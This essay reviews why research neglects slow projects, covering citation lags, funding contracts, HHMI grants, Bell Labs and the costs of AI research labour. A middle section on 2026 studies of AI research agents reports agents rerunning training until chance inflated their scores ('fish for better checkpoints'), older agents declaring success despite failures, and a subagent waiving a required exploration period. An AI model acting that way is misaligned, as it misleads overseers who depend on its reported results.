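
University scientists depend on citations rather than patents, and citations can come late for unusual work. In a 2017 paper, Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied research articles published in 2001 in every field. They counted an article as novel if it cited a combination of journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations of distant fields. Highly novel articles were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1% in the long run, but less likely in the first few years.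 They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and much of their extra recognition came from other fields.

A university or funder that judges people by recent citations will therefore undervalue some of its best work. But a novel paper isn't necessarily the product of a slow project. A scientist might combine two distant fields quickly, even if the resulting paper goes unnoticed for ten years. The study is therefore better evidence that early measures of success are misleading than that scientists avoid long projects.

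Tools can also change what scientists choose to study. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41.3 million natural science papers and identified those that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. But research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and papers that built on the same AI work engaged with one another 22% less. Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data.

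The differences between individual scientists probably overstate how much AI helped them, since ambitious, well-resourced scientists may have adopted it sooner. The narrowing is also modest, and it concerns topics, not the length of projects. Even so, it is a reason to worry about slow directions, because a new direction usually has little data. Most of the AI in the study was a tool used by human scientists, who still chose the questions.

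### Parallel work or its rewards?

In these models, whether adding people to a field makes it neglect slow projects depends on how they share results and rewards. In the vaccine example, a planner directing more companies has more reason to start with the slow project, whereas companies facing more competitors have less. In Zollman's model, scientists can all work at once and still find the better method if some of them keep testing it after discouraging results.

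The evidence from real researchers also suggests that slow projects are neglected mainly because of how researchers and firms are rewarded. Biologists who cared less about publishing first rushed less, and public funders were less reluctant than companies to fund long cancer trials. Neither comparison comes from an experiment, and public funders may choose different trials for other reasons. The evidence on information sharing is weaker because it comes mostly from simulations and laboratory games. Hao and colleagues' result may have a third cause, since a tool that works best with plentiful data could narrow research even if nobody competed for credit.

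SIEPR's *Race to the bottom*, a briefing from a Stanford economic policy institute, describes "scoop protection" policies that several journals have introduced to reduce unhealthy competition between scientists. If scientists who plan to publish in those journals start spending longer on each project, compared with similar scientists elsewhere, that would be good evidence that the race for credit was hurrying them. It would not show whether they had also begun to choose slower research directions.

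An experiment could test all three explanations together. Researchers could give teams the same set of quick and slow problems, and vary the number of teams, whether the first to finish takes the whole prize, and whether teams see one another's results. If teams neglected the slow problems only when the winner took everything, the cause would be the prize structure. If they did so only when they saw early failures, the cause would be information sharing. If adding teams had the same effect even with a shared prize and private results, the cause would be parallel work itself. The slow problems would have to produce no encouraging results for weeks, which makes the experiment expensive with human teams but fairly cheap with AI agents.

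## What AI research agents do when early results are poor

AI research agents would be convenient subjects for such an experiment, and several studies from 2026 record how they respond to poor results. On tasks that can be scored quickly, an agent that fails can try a variation and check the score again. Many research questions have no such score, so the agent has to judge whether a poor result reflects a flaw in the idea or only in the test.

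### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent one central question from each of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it started with. The papers were not yet public, so the agent could not look up the answers. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded its work as conference reviewers would.

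The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running on OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use tools, keep notes and start subagents. For each question it had $3,000 in model credits, separate credits for GPUs and a five-day deadline. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline to six days after the agent handed in drafts that its own AI reviewer had rejected.

| | Chatbot personality | Shift detector |
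|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Share of model credits used | Just over a third | About 40% |
| References in the agent's paper | 16 | 36 |
| References in the original paper | 52 | 69 |

Both grades were clear rejections, although the engineering went well. The agent ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines by itself. The graders also thought its opening hypotheses were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

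In both runs, the agent began with its most ambitious idea and dropped it within ten hours, after trying it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. On the detector question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then spent the rest of the run on a paper arguing that signals inside the model could not reveal the shift. Viet Nguyen, the grader, called this "a huge leap". If there was a 50% chance that such a signal existed, and each of the six quick tests had a 10% chance of finding an existing signal, six failures would lower the chance that it existed to only about 35%.

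On the personality question, the agent planned to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but gave up after one early null result. It also ended a search early because of encouraging results. It had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but settled on the first after five hours, when it saw some basic positive results, and did not pursue the others.

The agent got good criticism from a subagent, which reviewed each finished draft and never recommended acceptance. In its final review of the detector paper, the subagent objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which was essentially Nguyen's complaint. The agent usually responded to such reviews by adding caveats and narrowing its claims. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, observed that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting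 as it discarded each ...".

### The 48-hour rule and a second model

Kirgis and colleagues had seen the agent commit too early in pilot runs, so they told it to explore for 48 hours before it started writing. The rule did not work. A subagent could waive it by judging the exploration sufficient. The rule also controlled only when writing could begin, so the agent could obey it and still reject every idea after testing it only on a tiny dataset. The failure is therefore weak evidence about what a strictly enforced exploration period would do.

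They repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in the company's Codex agent software. This time, a program restarted the agent if it stopped with time and money left, and gave it a new review of its draft. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on moving from one hypothesis to the next, and began to scale up a candidate only after most of the money was gone. It found a real dataset with a natural shift, whereas the Claude runs had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. But even with the full budget spent, its experiments were still too small, and it also ended with a negative result.

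The study covers only two questions and five runs, two of which were pilots, so it can't show how often agents fail like this. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agent had to hand in a paper and could not simply report that it had found nothing, which may have encouraged it to present a null result as a discovery. A software bug reset its session 14 times in one run and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its memory of the work each time. Some of the project's leading researchers disclose in the paper that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control.

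Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report, mentions experts who think tighter control software would fix some of these problems. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time or money would have changed much. The Claude agent used less than half of its model credits, and the graders objected mainly to its choice of experiments and data, not to how many experiments it ran.

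### A keep-or-discard rule

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) gives the best example of software shaping what an agent tries. Over about ten weeks, one agent ran roughly 100 experiments in sequence, using some 2,400 GPU-hours. It had to design an unusual vision transformer that compares whole feature channels (the separate maps a network computes from an image) instead of patches. Each experiment changed one thing. If the result beat the best design so far, the agent kept the change. Otherwise it restored the old design and tried another idea.

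One early idea produced about 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a small image benchmark. Progress later stalled for several dozen experiments. The agent kept proposing small changes to the design that had last succeeded, and it became more cautious after bold ideas failed. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the stall to the keep-or-discard rule, which keeps only immediate improvements and so rules out any path that first makes results worse. They attribute the rest to the agent's caution and its preference for papers it already knew.

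An agent that rejects every change that lowers accuracy when tested alone may be unable to find some good designs. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by 0.5 points, another lowers it by 0.3, and the two together raise it by 2. The agent would test each change, reject it and never try the combination, however many experiments it ran.

Chance makes the rule harsher, because the best design so far probably scored well partly because of a lucky run. If its recorded score is one standard deviation above its true average, a new design whose true average is half a standard deviation higher than the old one's has only a 31% chance of beating that score in a single run. The new design also has to beat the old one using settings that suit the old one.

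Progress resumed after the researchers gave the agent access to the literature and let it change the code more freely. They later required bold structural ideas and listed five examples, and the agent tried versions of all five. The underlying model had not changed, which supports the view that the workflow had been limiting the agent. But this was one run, the researchers made several changes at once, and nobody ran the same agent without the keep-or-discard rule, so the case against the rule is mainly theoretical. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest setting aside part of the budget for long shots and retesting old decisions when the scale changes.

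### Dropping a method that works

When an agent abandons an idea, it is usually unclear whether the idea was good. InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, avoids this problem by comparing what agents produce with a method that human researchers have already shown to work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes after its initial training. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing one.

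GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper. On a generous count, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. On a stricter count, which included only the legitimate part of the technique and allowed for its slower training, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

Both agents hid their poor results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will score about 1.5 points above the method's average.

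Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind. The difference may come from the task, since the goal in InnovationEval was a higher score, while a conference paper can report a negative finding. The agents in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, built on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, sometimes declared success despite obvious failures. Agents therefore don't always give up too early, and a workflow that forbids giving up could lead to more inflated results.

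Fable 5.1, a newer model, had probably seen the SDPO paper in its training data. It started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several negative experiments. This is an unusually clear false negative, because the method was known to work. Suppose an agent gives a published method a 90% chance of working on its task, and each attempt has a 25% chance of reproducing the benefit if the method works. After four failures, the agent should still give the method a 74% chance of working, and should look for a mistake in its own code or settings before moving on.

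GPT-6 Astra, which also seems to have recalled the paper, got the highest score with a partial version of the same method. It still fell short of the original result, so carrying out a known idea was hard too. One abandoned attempt isn't enough to tell how often agents abandon ideas too early, and InnovationEval has so far used only one method for comparison.

### Null results and early leaders in a large group

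Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues studied a much larger group of agents in *A Society of AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies, shared them on a server and reviewed one another's work. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, reports that 552 of the abstracts described null results. In 68% of these, the agents treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof of no effect.

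That inference is usually wrong when a test is small, because a typical pilot study misses a modest benefit most of the time. Human researchers often make the same mistake, so the 68% doesn't show that agents are worse. But agents can produce such studies much faster, and each one may discourage others from pursuing the idea. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. In one group of results, an apparent "collapse" in self-improvement was really thousands of error messages from a service that was rejecting requests.

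The laboratories gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and agents then cited both equally often. Equal credit removes a reason to exaggerate success. It could also make agents more likely to abandon good directions if they get credit for a null result without showing that their test could have detected an effect.

In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. This would most hurt ideas that are slow to show results, much as in Zollman's fully connected groups of scientists. Because the trials changed what the agents could see, they are better evidence of a workflow fault than the stall in Safdar and Saadeldin's single run.

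### Where agents beat the experts

The most favourable evidence for agents comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported back. Each run had up to 40 hours of computation on one H100 GPU. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each task, and *TasteVal* compared the models with the best human attempt.

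Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*, which is the computation the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the computation the model needed. A model with a multiplier of 2 reaches that score in half the expert's time on the same hardware.

| Model | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (seven tasks) | 1.68 | 0.76–3.81 |
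| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 |

Opus 5.5 therefore beat the best experts while using less than half the computation. It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for a person. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8, so today's agents might do considerably better on their two questions. Owen and Bye also call recent progress exceptionally fast, even though their own agents did poorly.

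The models' speed has improved more than the quality of their final results. That quality, regardless of how much computation they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Newer models do make better use of long runs. In the last 10 of the 40 hours, the chosen solution still improved in 43% of Fable 5.1's runs, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

Even strong models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also rarely gave up on an idea partway through an experiment, though it did so in its attempt at SDPO.

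All eight tasks gave a reliable score, typically within ten minutes. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of them. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057, though with so few tasks either drop could be due to chance. If the drops are real, the lack of a quick score explains part of the gap between TasteVal and the two NeurIPS questions.

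In a sample of 540 of the models' chosen solutions, none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' solutions did either, so the lack of new ideas explains less than it might seem to.

TasteVal also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can tell which directions are worth pursuing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests that skill by having models choose between pairs of AI safety proposals. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

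### Faults of the model and faults of the workflow

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the workflow matters by keeping the model the same and changing only the software around it. It compared several systems on programming and algorithm-design tasks. In one run of a rival system called CORAL, the last improvement came after 231 million tokens of a one-billion-token budget. The agents then kept declaring their solutions optimal, and in 98% of the final 1,500 sessions they used no tools. Restarting them did not help, because CORAL resumed the same conversation in which each agent had decided to stop.

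In Zhang and colleagues' system, every agent starts with a fresh conversation and a short record of past results. An Advisor agent reads the results from all directions and assigns the next experiments to other agents. Its record separates ideas that ran properly and did not help from ideas whose code failed, so a crash does not count as evidence against a direction. An agent can also keep improving a version that is behind the overall best, even though a keep-or-discard rule would delete it.

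Using the same models as its rivals, this system had the best final result on every task. On the main task, making a piece of low-level code run faster, all three of its runs beat all nine runs of the rival systems. It also matched the best rival's final result on that task with 93% fewer tokens when both used GPT-5.5. Most of the other comparisons rest on one run per system, and all the tasks have automatic scores.

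A shorter comparison could have led a developer to reject the better system. On four large programming tasks, the new system was behind the strongest rival after a quarter of the budget but ahead on all four at the end.

Workflows can also lead agents to return to a weak result. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a community of about 10,000 agents, in which a few hundred lead agents apply for computing grants. One laboratory of agents found a small gain from growing a language model out of a smaller trained one. Another won a grant to rebuild the experiment and count the smaller model's training in the total computation. The second laboratory found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to about 30% less computation. Other laboratories that tested the claim did not all agree, so the larger figure may be wrong.

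Some faults persist when the agent software changes. Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw and GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex both rejected ideas after tests that were too small. On OpenClaw, the agent could have had a subagent with no memory of the failed attempts start over, but it rarely did. When Kirgis and colleagues asked Fable 5 to improve the control software using the logs of their pilot runs, it made sweeping changes based on single examples. The weak handling of chance results in TasteVal fits the same pattern.

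The crowding, the stalled conversations and probably much of the agent's preference for small changes therefore seem to be caused by faults in the workflow. Treating a weak null result as proof seems more like a fault of the models, since it appears across several models and tasks and persisted after a reviewer gave a correct warning.

The division isn't strict, because a workflow can get better judgement from the same model. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It then often predicted results and wrote down what would make it stop an experiment. It used computation 1.38 times as efficiently, but the gain could be due to chance (95% interval 0.86 to 2.18).

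### An experiment that would separate them

Researchers could find out which matters more by varying the model and the stopping rule independently, using ideas whose real value they already know. The ideas would have to come from finished but unpublished projects, so that no model could recall the outcomes, as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra seem to have done. Half would be ideas that failed their early tests but worked later, and the other half would be similar-looking ideas that never worked. Each agent would receive an idea, its discouraging early results and the same budget.

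Half the runs would use an older model and half a newer one. Within each half, some agents would work under a keep-or-discard rule. For the others, the software would block the agent from closing a direction until it had tried a fixed number of settings and then run a test with at least 80% power to detect a worthwhile benefit. No subagent could waive this requirement. The researchers would then count how many good ideas each group dropped and how much it spent on bad ones. The experiment has to include bad ideas because an agent that never gave up would keep every good idea but waste a great deal of money.

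If the stricter rule saved about the same number of good ideas with each model, the workflow would be the main problem. If the newer model dropped far fewer good ideas under both rules, the main problem would be the older model's judgement. If the rule helped only the newer model, that would mean extra testing is useful only to an agent that can design a good test.

An experiment would need about 42 runs under each rule to detect, with 80% power, a fall from 70% to 40% in the share of good ideas that agents drop. The same 84 runs could also compare the two models. Another 84 runs on bad ideas would bring the total to 168, which would cost about $504,000 at $3,000 in model credits per run, plus GPU time. Agents would probably make similar mistakes in repeated runs on one project, so the researchers would need dozens of different projects, and finding those could be harder than paying for the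 agents.

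## Whether funding that tolerates early failure gets better results

A strict stopping rule can discourage researchers from starting risky projects, because those who expect to lose their funding after one bad year have good reason to choose safe ones. Advocates of patience therefore want funders to promise to tolerate early failure. Economists have examined this idea with a mathematical model, a laboratory game, and comparisons of real scientists and companies.

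### Paying for late success

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a funder and a researcher over two periods. In each period the researcher can use a known method, try a new one or do no work, and the funder sees only whether the result is a success. The new method is at first less likely to succeed than the known one, but one success makes it look better. A researcher who explores therefore keeps the new method after a success and returns to the known one after a failure.

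Suppose a researcher has a known method that works half the time and a new one that has a 40% chance of always working and a 60% chance of never working. Using the known method for two years gives 1.0 success on average. Trying the new method gives 0.4 in the first year. In the second year, the researcher keeps the new method if it worked and otherwise returns to the known one, which gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, for a total of 1.1. If a success is worth $100,000 to the funder, trying the new method is worth an extra $10,000 on average. But the new method also takes extra effort, which the researcher values at $2,000 a year, or $2,800 on average over the two years, because there is only a 40% chance of using it in the second year.

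| What the funder pays | Researcher's gain from repeating | Researcher's gain from exploring |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for every success | $10,000 | $8,200 |
| $16,000 for a second-year success only | $8,000 | $8,400 |
| $16,000 for a second-year success only, with dismissal after a first-year failure | $4,000 | $3,600 |

An ordinary bonus leads the researcher to repeat the known method. To make exploring pay better, the funder would have to offer more than $28,000 per success, which would cost about $31,000 on average. Paying only for a second-year success costs $11,200. A first-year success earns nothing because the known method is more likely to produce one, so a bonus for it would encourage the researcher to use that method instead of exploring.

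The threat of dismissal makes repeating the better choice again. A severance payment of $5,000 reverses this, because exploring fails in the first year 60% of the time, compared with 50% for repeating. Exploring then brings in $6,600 and repeating $6,500, while someone who did no work and always failed would get only $5,000. In Manso's model, the cheapest contract includes a reward for failure only when the new method is especially likely to fail at first.

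The funder also has to make the promise in advance. Manso proves that if the new method takes the researcher enough effort, no series of one-period contracts will lead to exploration. Paying for success in the first period favours the known method, and paying for failure favours doing nothing. The funder must tell the researcher how the first attempt went, because the plan depends on switching methods after a failure.

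Tolerance is not always best. If the main danger is that people won't work, the threat of dismissal helps. Exploring also has to lead to enough later successes to make up for early failures. In Manso's illustrative example, the known method has a 50% chance of success, while the new one starts at 30% and rises to 70% after one success. A researcher who tries the new method first, then sticks with whichever looks better, averages 0.86 successes over two periods, compared with 1.0 for using the known method throughout. Exploring takes five periods to come out ahead.

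### A lemonade stand

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on 379 people at Harvard Business School's computer laboratory. Each ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods, choosing its location, price, recipe and colour. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a strategy for the business district and mentioned never having tried anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe and a lower price.

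| Pay | Share of early choices away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from the last ten periods | 82% | 80% |
| The same, with dismissal after ten periods if profits are low | 47% | 45% |
| The same, with dismissal and severance pay | 59% | 65% |

People whose pay depended only on the last ten periods explored most and earned the highest average profits for the stand. They did not slack off during the ten unpaid periods. They spent about 31 seconds on each decision, compared with 24 for people on a fixed wage. The fixed-wage group explored fairly often but kept poorer records of what they had tried.

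The benefit of severance pay is less certain. The last column leaves out people who were dismissed, and more people were dismissed in the group with severance pay (27% compared with 18%). When Ederer and Manso looked at where everyone stood after ten periods, the difference between the two groups could easily have been chance.

People might also have guessed the right strategy from their pay scheme. In another version, they saw both profit-sharing schemes and rolled a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the scheme that paid only for late profits, 69% still ended at the school. Another problem is harder to fix. Ederer and Manso designed a game in which exploring was the right choice. If the business district had been the best location, the same pay would have encouraged people to waste ten periods looking elsewhere. The game shows that pay can change how much people explore,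 but a funder still has to judge whether a better option is likely to exist.

### Howard Hughes investigators

The best-known evidence on working scientists comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that supports biomedical researchers at universities. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who relied on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

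| | HHMI appointment | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Five years | Three to five years |
| Pays for | A person | A specific project |
| First renewal | Fairly lenient | As strict as any other review |
| After a failed renewal | Two more years of reduced support | Support ends |
| Feedback | Detailed, from leading scientists | More limited |

HHMI tries to pick the best scientists, so a simple comparison would be unfair. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an appointment from their earlier record, and gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the people HHMI chose. In a common version of this method, a prizewinner with an estimated chance p gets a weight of p/(1 − p). If HHMI appoints one in ten scientists with a certain kind of record, each of the other nine gets a weight of 1/9, so together they count as much as the one appointee. Azoulay and colleagues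 then compared how much each group's work changed after the appointments, which removes any constant difference between the groups.

They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%, and increased the number of flops by 35%. They counted a paper as a flop if it was cited less than the scientist's least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' ages. HHMI scientists also moved further from their old topics, judging by the keywords attached to their papers, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

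The weighting can only adjust for what appears in a scientist's record. An HHMI panel might also hear about an exciting unpublished result and appoint someone who was about to make a breakthrough anyway. Azoulay and colleagues reply that a rising star should have fewer flops, whereas flops rose by 35%. But the total number of papers rose by 39%, so the share that flopped hardly changed, while the share that became big hits rose by about 40%. This is evidence against a simple improvement in ability, but weaker evidence that each paper had become a bigger gamble.

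An HHMI appointment also brings more money, more prestige and less time spent writing applications. Prestige probably explains little of the result. In 2014 Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang checked whether an appointment brought extra citations to papers the scientist had already published, and found only a small, short-lived increase. Money is harder to rule out. The HHMI study is good evidence that the whole package helped some already excellent scientists, but not that lenient renewal was the reason. A comparison with scientists whom HHMI had narrowly rejected would control better for selection, but it still wouldn't separate the effects of the package's parts.

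NIH's in-house laboratories offer another comparison, because NIH reviews their scientists mainly on past work. *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants* finds that outside grants produced more papers and citations per dollar, while the in-house laboratories did better at producing work that influenced later clinical research. Which system gets better results may therefore depend on which results a funder values. The two groups of scientists also differ in many ways besides how NIH reviews them.

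### Patient investors

Venture capital firms buy shares in young companies, usually in several rounds, and can stop whenever a company disappoints. Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, measured each firm's tolerance by how long it had kept investing in earlier companies that it eventually wrote off. They then looked at other companies the firm had backed that later went public. Those with more tolerant investors had better patent records, especially if they faced a high risk of failure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Advantage of Tolerating Failure* adds that the effect was much stronger when the investors had invested early, and that it lasted for years after the company went public.

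Tolerant investors may choose more inventive companies, although Tian and Wang report tests against that explanation. A bigger limitation for a funder is that the sample contains only companies that reached the stock market, so it leaves out most of the cost of tolerance. Suppose one company in five succeeds, and each success needs $10 million. A strict investor gives up on each failure after $2 million, and a tolerant one after $4 million. With $100 million, the strict investor can expect 5.6 successes and the tolerant one only 3.8. To catch up, the tolerant investor would need one company in three to succeed, or successes worth about 44% more each. Patent records from companies that reached the stock market cannot show whether either happened. An investor who keeps funding doomed companies may also be doing so because of the money already spent.

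### Bell Labs

Many arguments for patient funding cite Bell Labs, which AT&T founded in 1925. AT&T had a near-monopoly on American telephone service until 1984, and regulators let it cover its research costs through telephone charges, so managers could plan decades ahead without worrying much about competitors. Researchers there invented the transistor, built the 1954 silicon solar cell, and laid the foundations of information theory. Two of them also discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang while working with a sensitive radio antenna.

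The transistor is the best example of the laboratory's patience. The telephone company had an obvious use for it because the network depended on vacuum tubes, which used a lot of power and burned out, and on slow mechanical switches. In 1945 William Shockley designed a solid amplifier that should have worked in theory, but it produced no measurable effect. The group kept working on the idea, and within about a year the failed test had led to a better question. John Bardeen proposed in 1946 that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were blocking the electric field, and the group began to study surfaces. Bardeen and Walter Brattain had a working transistor by the end of 1947.

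Bell Labs could also be patient with ideas that failed. Its engineers worked for decades on hollow metal pipes to carry long-distance telephone calls, but optical fibre surpassed the pipes when they were nearly ready. The Picturephone, a video telephone that AT&T began selling in 1970, attracted hardly any customers.

Bell Labs had protected income, long horizons, exceptional staff, practical problems close at hand and a factory arm that could make what it invented, all at the same time. It also worked while solid-state physics was advancing quickly and the military was paying for a lot of electronics. Other countries had telephone monopolies, and none of their laboratories matched its record, so protected income was evidently not enough. But someone who wants to copy Bell Labs can't tell from this one case which advantages mattered, such as whether the long horizons would have worked without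 the nearby problems, or vice versa.

### Would longer grants help?

Grant length is easier for a funder to change. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a representative sample of American academics how a hypothetical grant with randomly chosen features would affect their research. A longer grant made tenured professors somewhat more willing to take risks but had no such effect on other researchers, perhaps because a ten-year grant offers little security to someone whose job is up for renewal next year. Both longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed, which suggests that scientists race partly for money as well as credit. Researchers may behave differently with real grants, though.

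A funder could test the effect of grant length by choosing winners as usual, then randomly giving some five years of funding and others ten, with the same yearly budget. Selection could not explain a difference between the groups. If the ten-year group changed topics more and produced more hits and more flops, the extra time would be the likely cause. If the groups did equally well, HHMI's advantage probably came from something else, such as its money, its lenient reviews or its choice of people. The trial would not show whether longer grants attract different applicants. The funder would also have to count what the five-year group achieved after their grants ended, including the people who failed to win another.

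Such a trial could be fairly small if the effect were as large as HHMI's. If scientists on five-year grants produced an average of one top-cited paper in ten years, with a standard deviation of two, detecting a doubling would take about 64 scientists in each group, while detecting a 20% increase would take about 1,600. These figures use the rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group, where d is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The long wait for results is a bigger obstacle, especially because unusual work tends to be cited late.

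No funder appears to have announced a trial of this kind. IFP, a Washington think tank, argues in *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026) that most proposals for improving science funding lack strong evidence, and that American agencies need to be able to run experiments on their own programmes.

Meanwhile, a new policy introduced without such a test requires NIH to pay for multiyear grants in a single lump sum. This gives the winners more certainty, but there are fewer of them. The number of researchers who won NIH's standard grant fell from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025, according to *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*, a notice from AONL, an American association of nursing leaders. The success rate for researchers within ten years of their degree fell from 26% to 19%, partly because more of them applied.

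Some of this drop in new grants should be temporary. Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and starts 20 five-year grants annually, each costing $1 million a year. If it switches to paying every new grant as a lump sum, older grants still take $80 million in the first year, and the remaining $20 million pays for only four new ones. The number then rises by four each year and is back to 20 in the fifth. NIH's drop was much smaller because it still paid many grants year by year. Making grants longer would permanently reduce the number of new ones. With ten-year grants, the agency could start only ten a year, whether it paid for them annually or up front.

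The Nintil blog post *Fund People, not Projects V* argues that a series of shorter grants with milestones could bring most of the benefits of long grants while letting the funder adjust the funding along the way. The funder must then decide how far apart to put the milestones, which is difficult because researchers may avoid projects that can't reach the first one in time. This fits the deep-sea grid, where the longest stretch without useful feedback matters more than the total length.

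Manso's result about one-period contracts applies to grants that reward success or failure in each period, so it doesn't rule out every series of short grants. A funder who can judge the work itself could renew a grant because the researchers had learned why their first attempt failed. Bardeen's explanation of why Shockley's amplifier failed would have passed that kind of review in 1946, when the group still had nothing that could amplify a telephone call.

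## Whether cheap AI research labour makes long projects more or less common

Long projects are expensive partly because somebody has to pay researchers for years. AI research agents could make them much cheaper. The agents that competed with 28 AI safety researchers cost about $4 an hour. At that rate, one agent could work day and night on an unfashionable direction for a year for about $35,000. Agents also don't face career pressures such as finishing a thesis, renewing a contract or avoiding a demotion like Karikó's at the University of Pennsylvania. If labour is the obstacle, laboratories should soon sustain many more long projects.

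Cheap AI labour may not make long projects more common, because other things often limit them. Experiments still need scarce computing power, and clinical trials still take years. Agents are also improving so quickly that a funder may prefer to wait for better ones. Even when labour is cheap, projects may still be abandoned early. Agents have dropped hypotheses within hours of a weak result, and the people who choose the agents' projects still face career pressure and competition.

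### When labour becomes 100 times cheaper

If agents make research labour 100 times cheaper while the price of computing stays the same, a project's total cost falls by a fraction 0.99s, where s is labour's original share of that cost.

| Project | Labour before | Computing | Total before | Total after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-heavy | $6 million | $4 million | $10 million | $4.06 million | 59% |
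| Compute-heavy | $1 million | $50 million | $51 million | $50.01 million | 2% |
| Small test | $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,900 | 89% |

A laboratory could now run more than twice as many labour-heavy projects on the same budget. A compute-heavy project still costs almost as much as before, and even free labour would barely lower that cost.

Small tests get cheaper fastest. The money for one labour-heavy project used to pay for 100 small tests and now pays for 372, so a laboratory gives up more tests for each long project it starts. Long projects could therefore become more numerous but make up a smaller share of research.

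The calculation assumes that agents can do all the labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) warns that human labour could still hold research back if agents can help with only some of the work. If people had to do a tenth of the labour at the old price, the labour-heavy project would cost 53% less. The need for human labour could affect the project's length more than its cost. If the labour used to take five years, the human tenth would still take six months.

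The price of computing may not stay the same either. The savings on ten labour-heavy projects would pay for 14 more, but those 14 would need another $56 million of computing. If many laboratories tried to expand this way, they would bid up the price of chips. A laboratory that could not get more chips would still have only ten projects, with some money left over.

### Can labour replace computing power?

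A laboratory short of chips might use extra labour to compensate. Agents could, for example, plan each experiment more carefully or learn more from small models. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If labour becomes 1% cheaper relative to computing, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will use about σ% more labour per unit of computing. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

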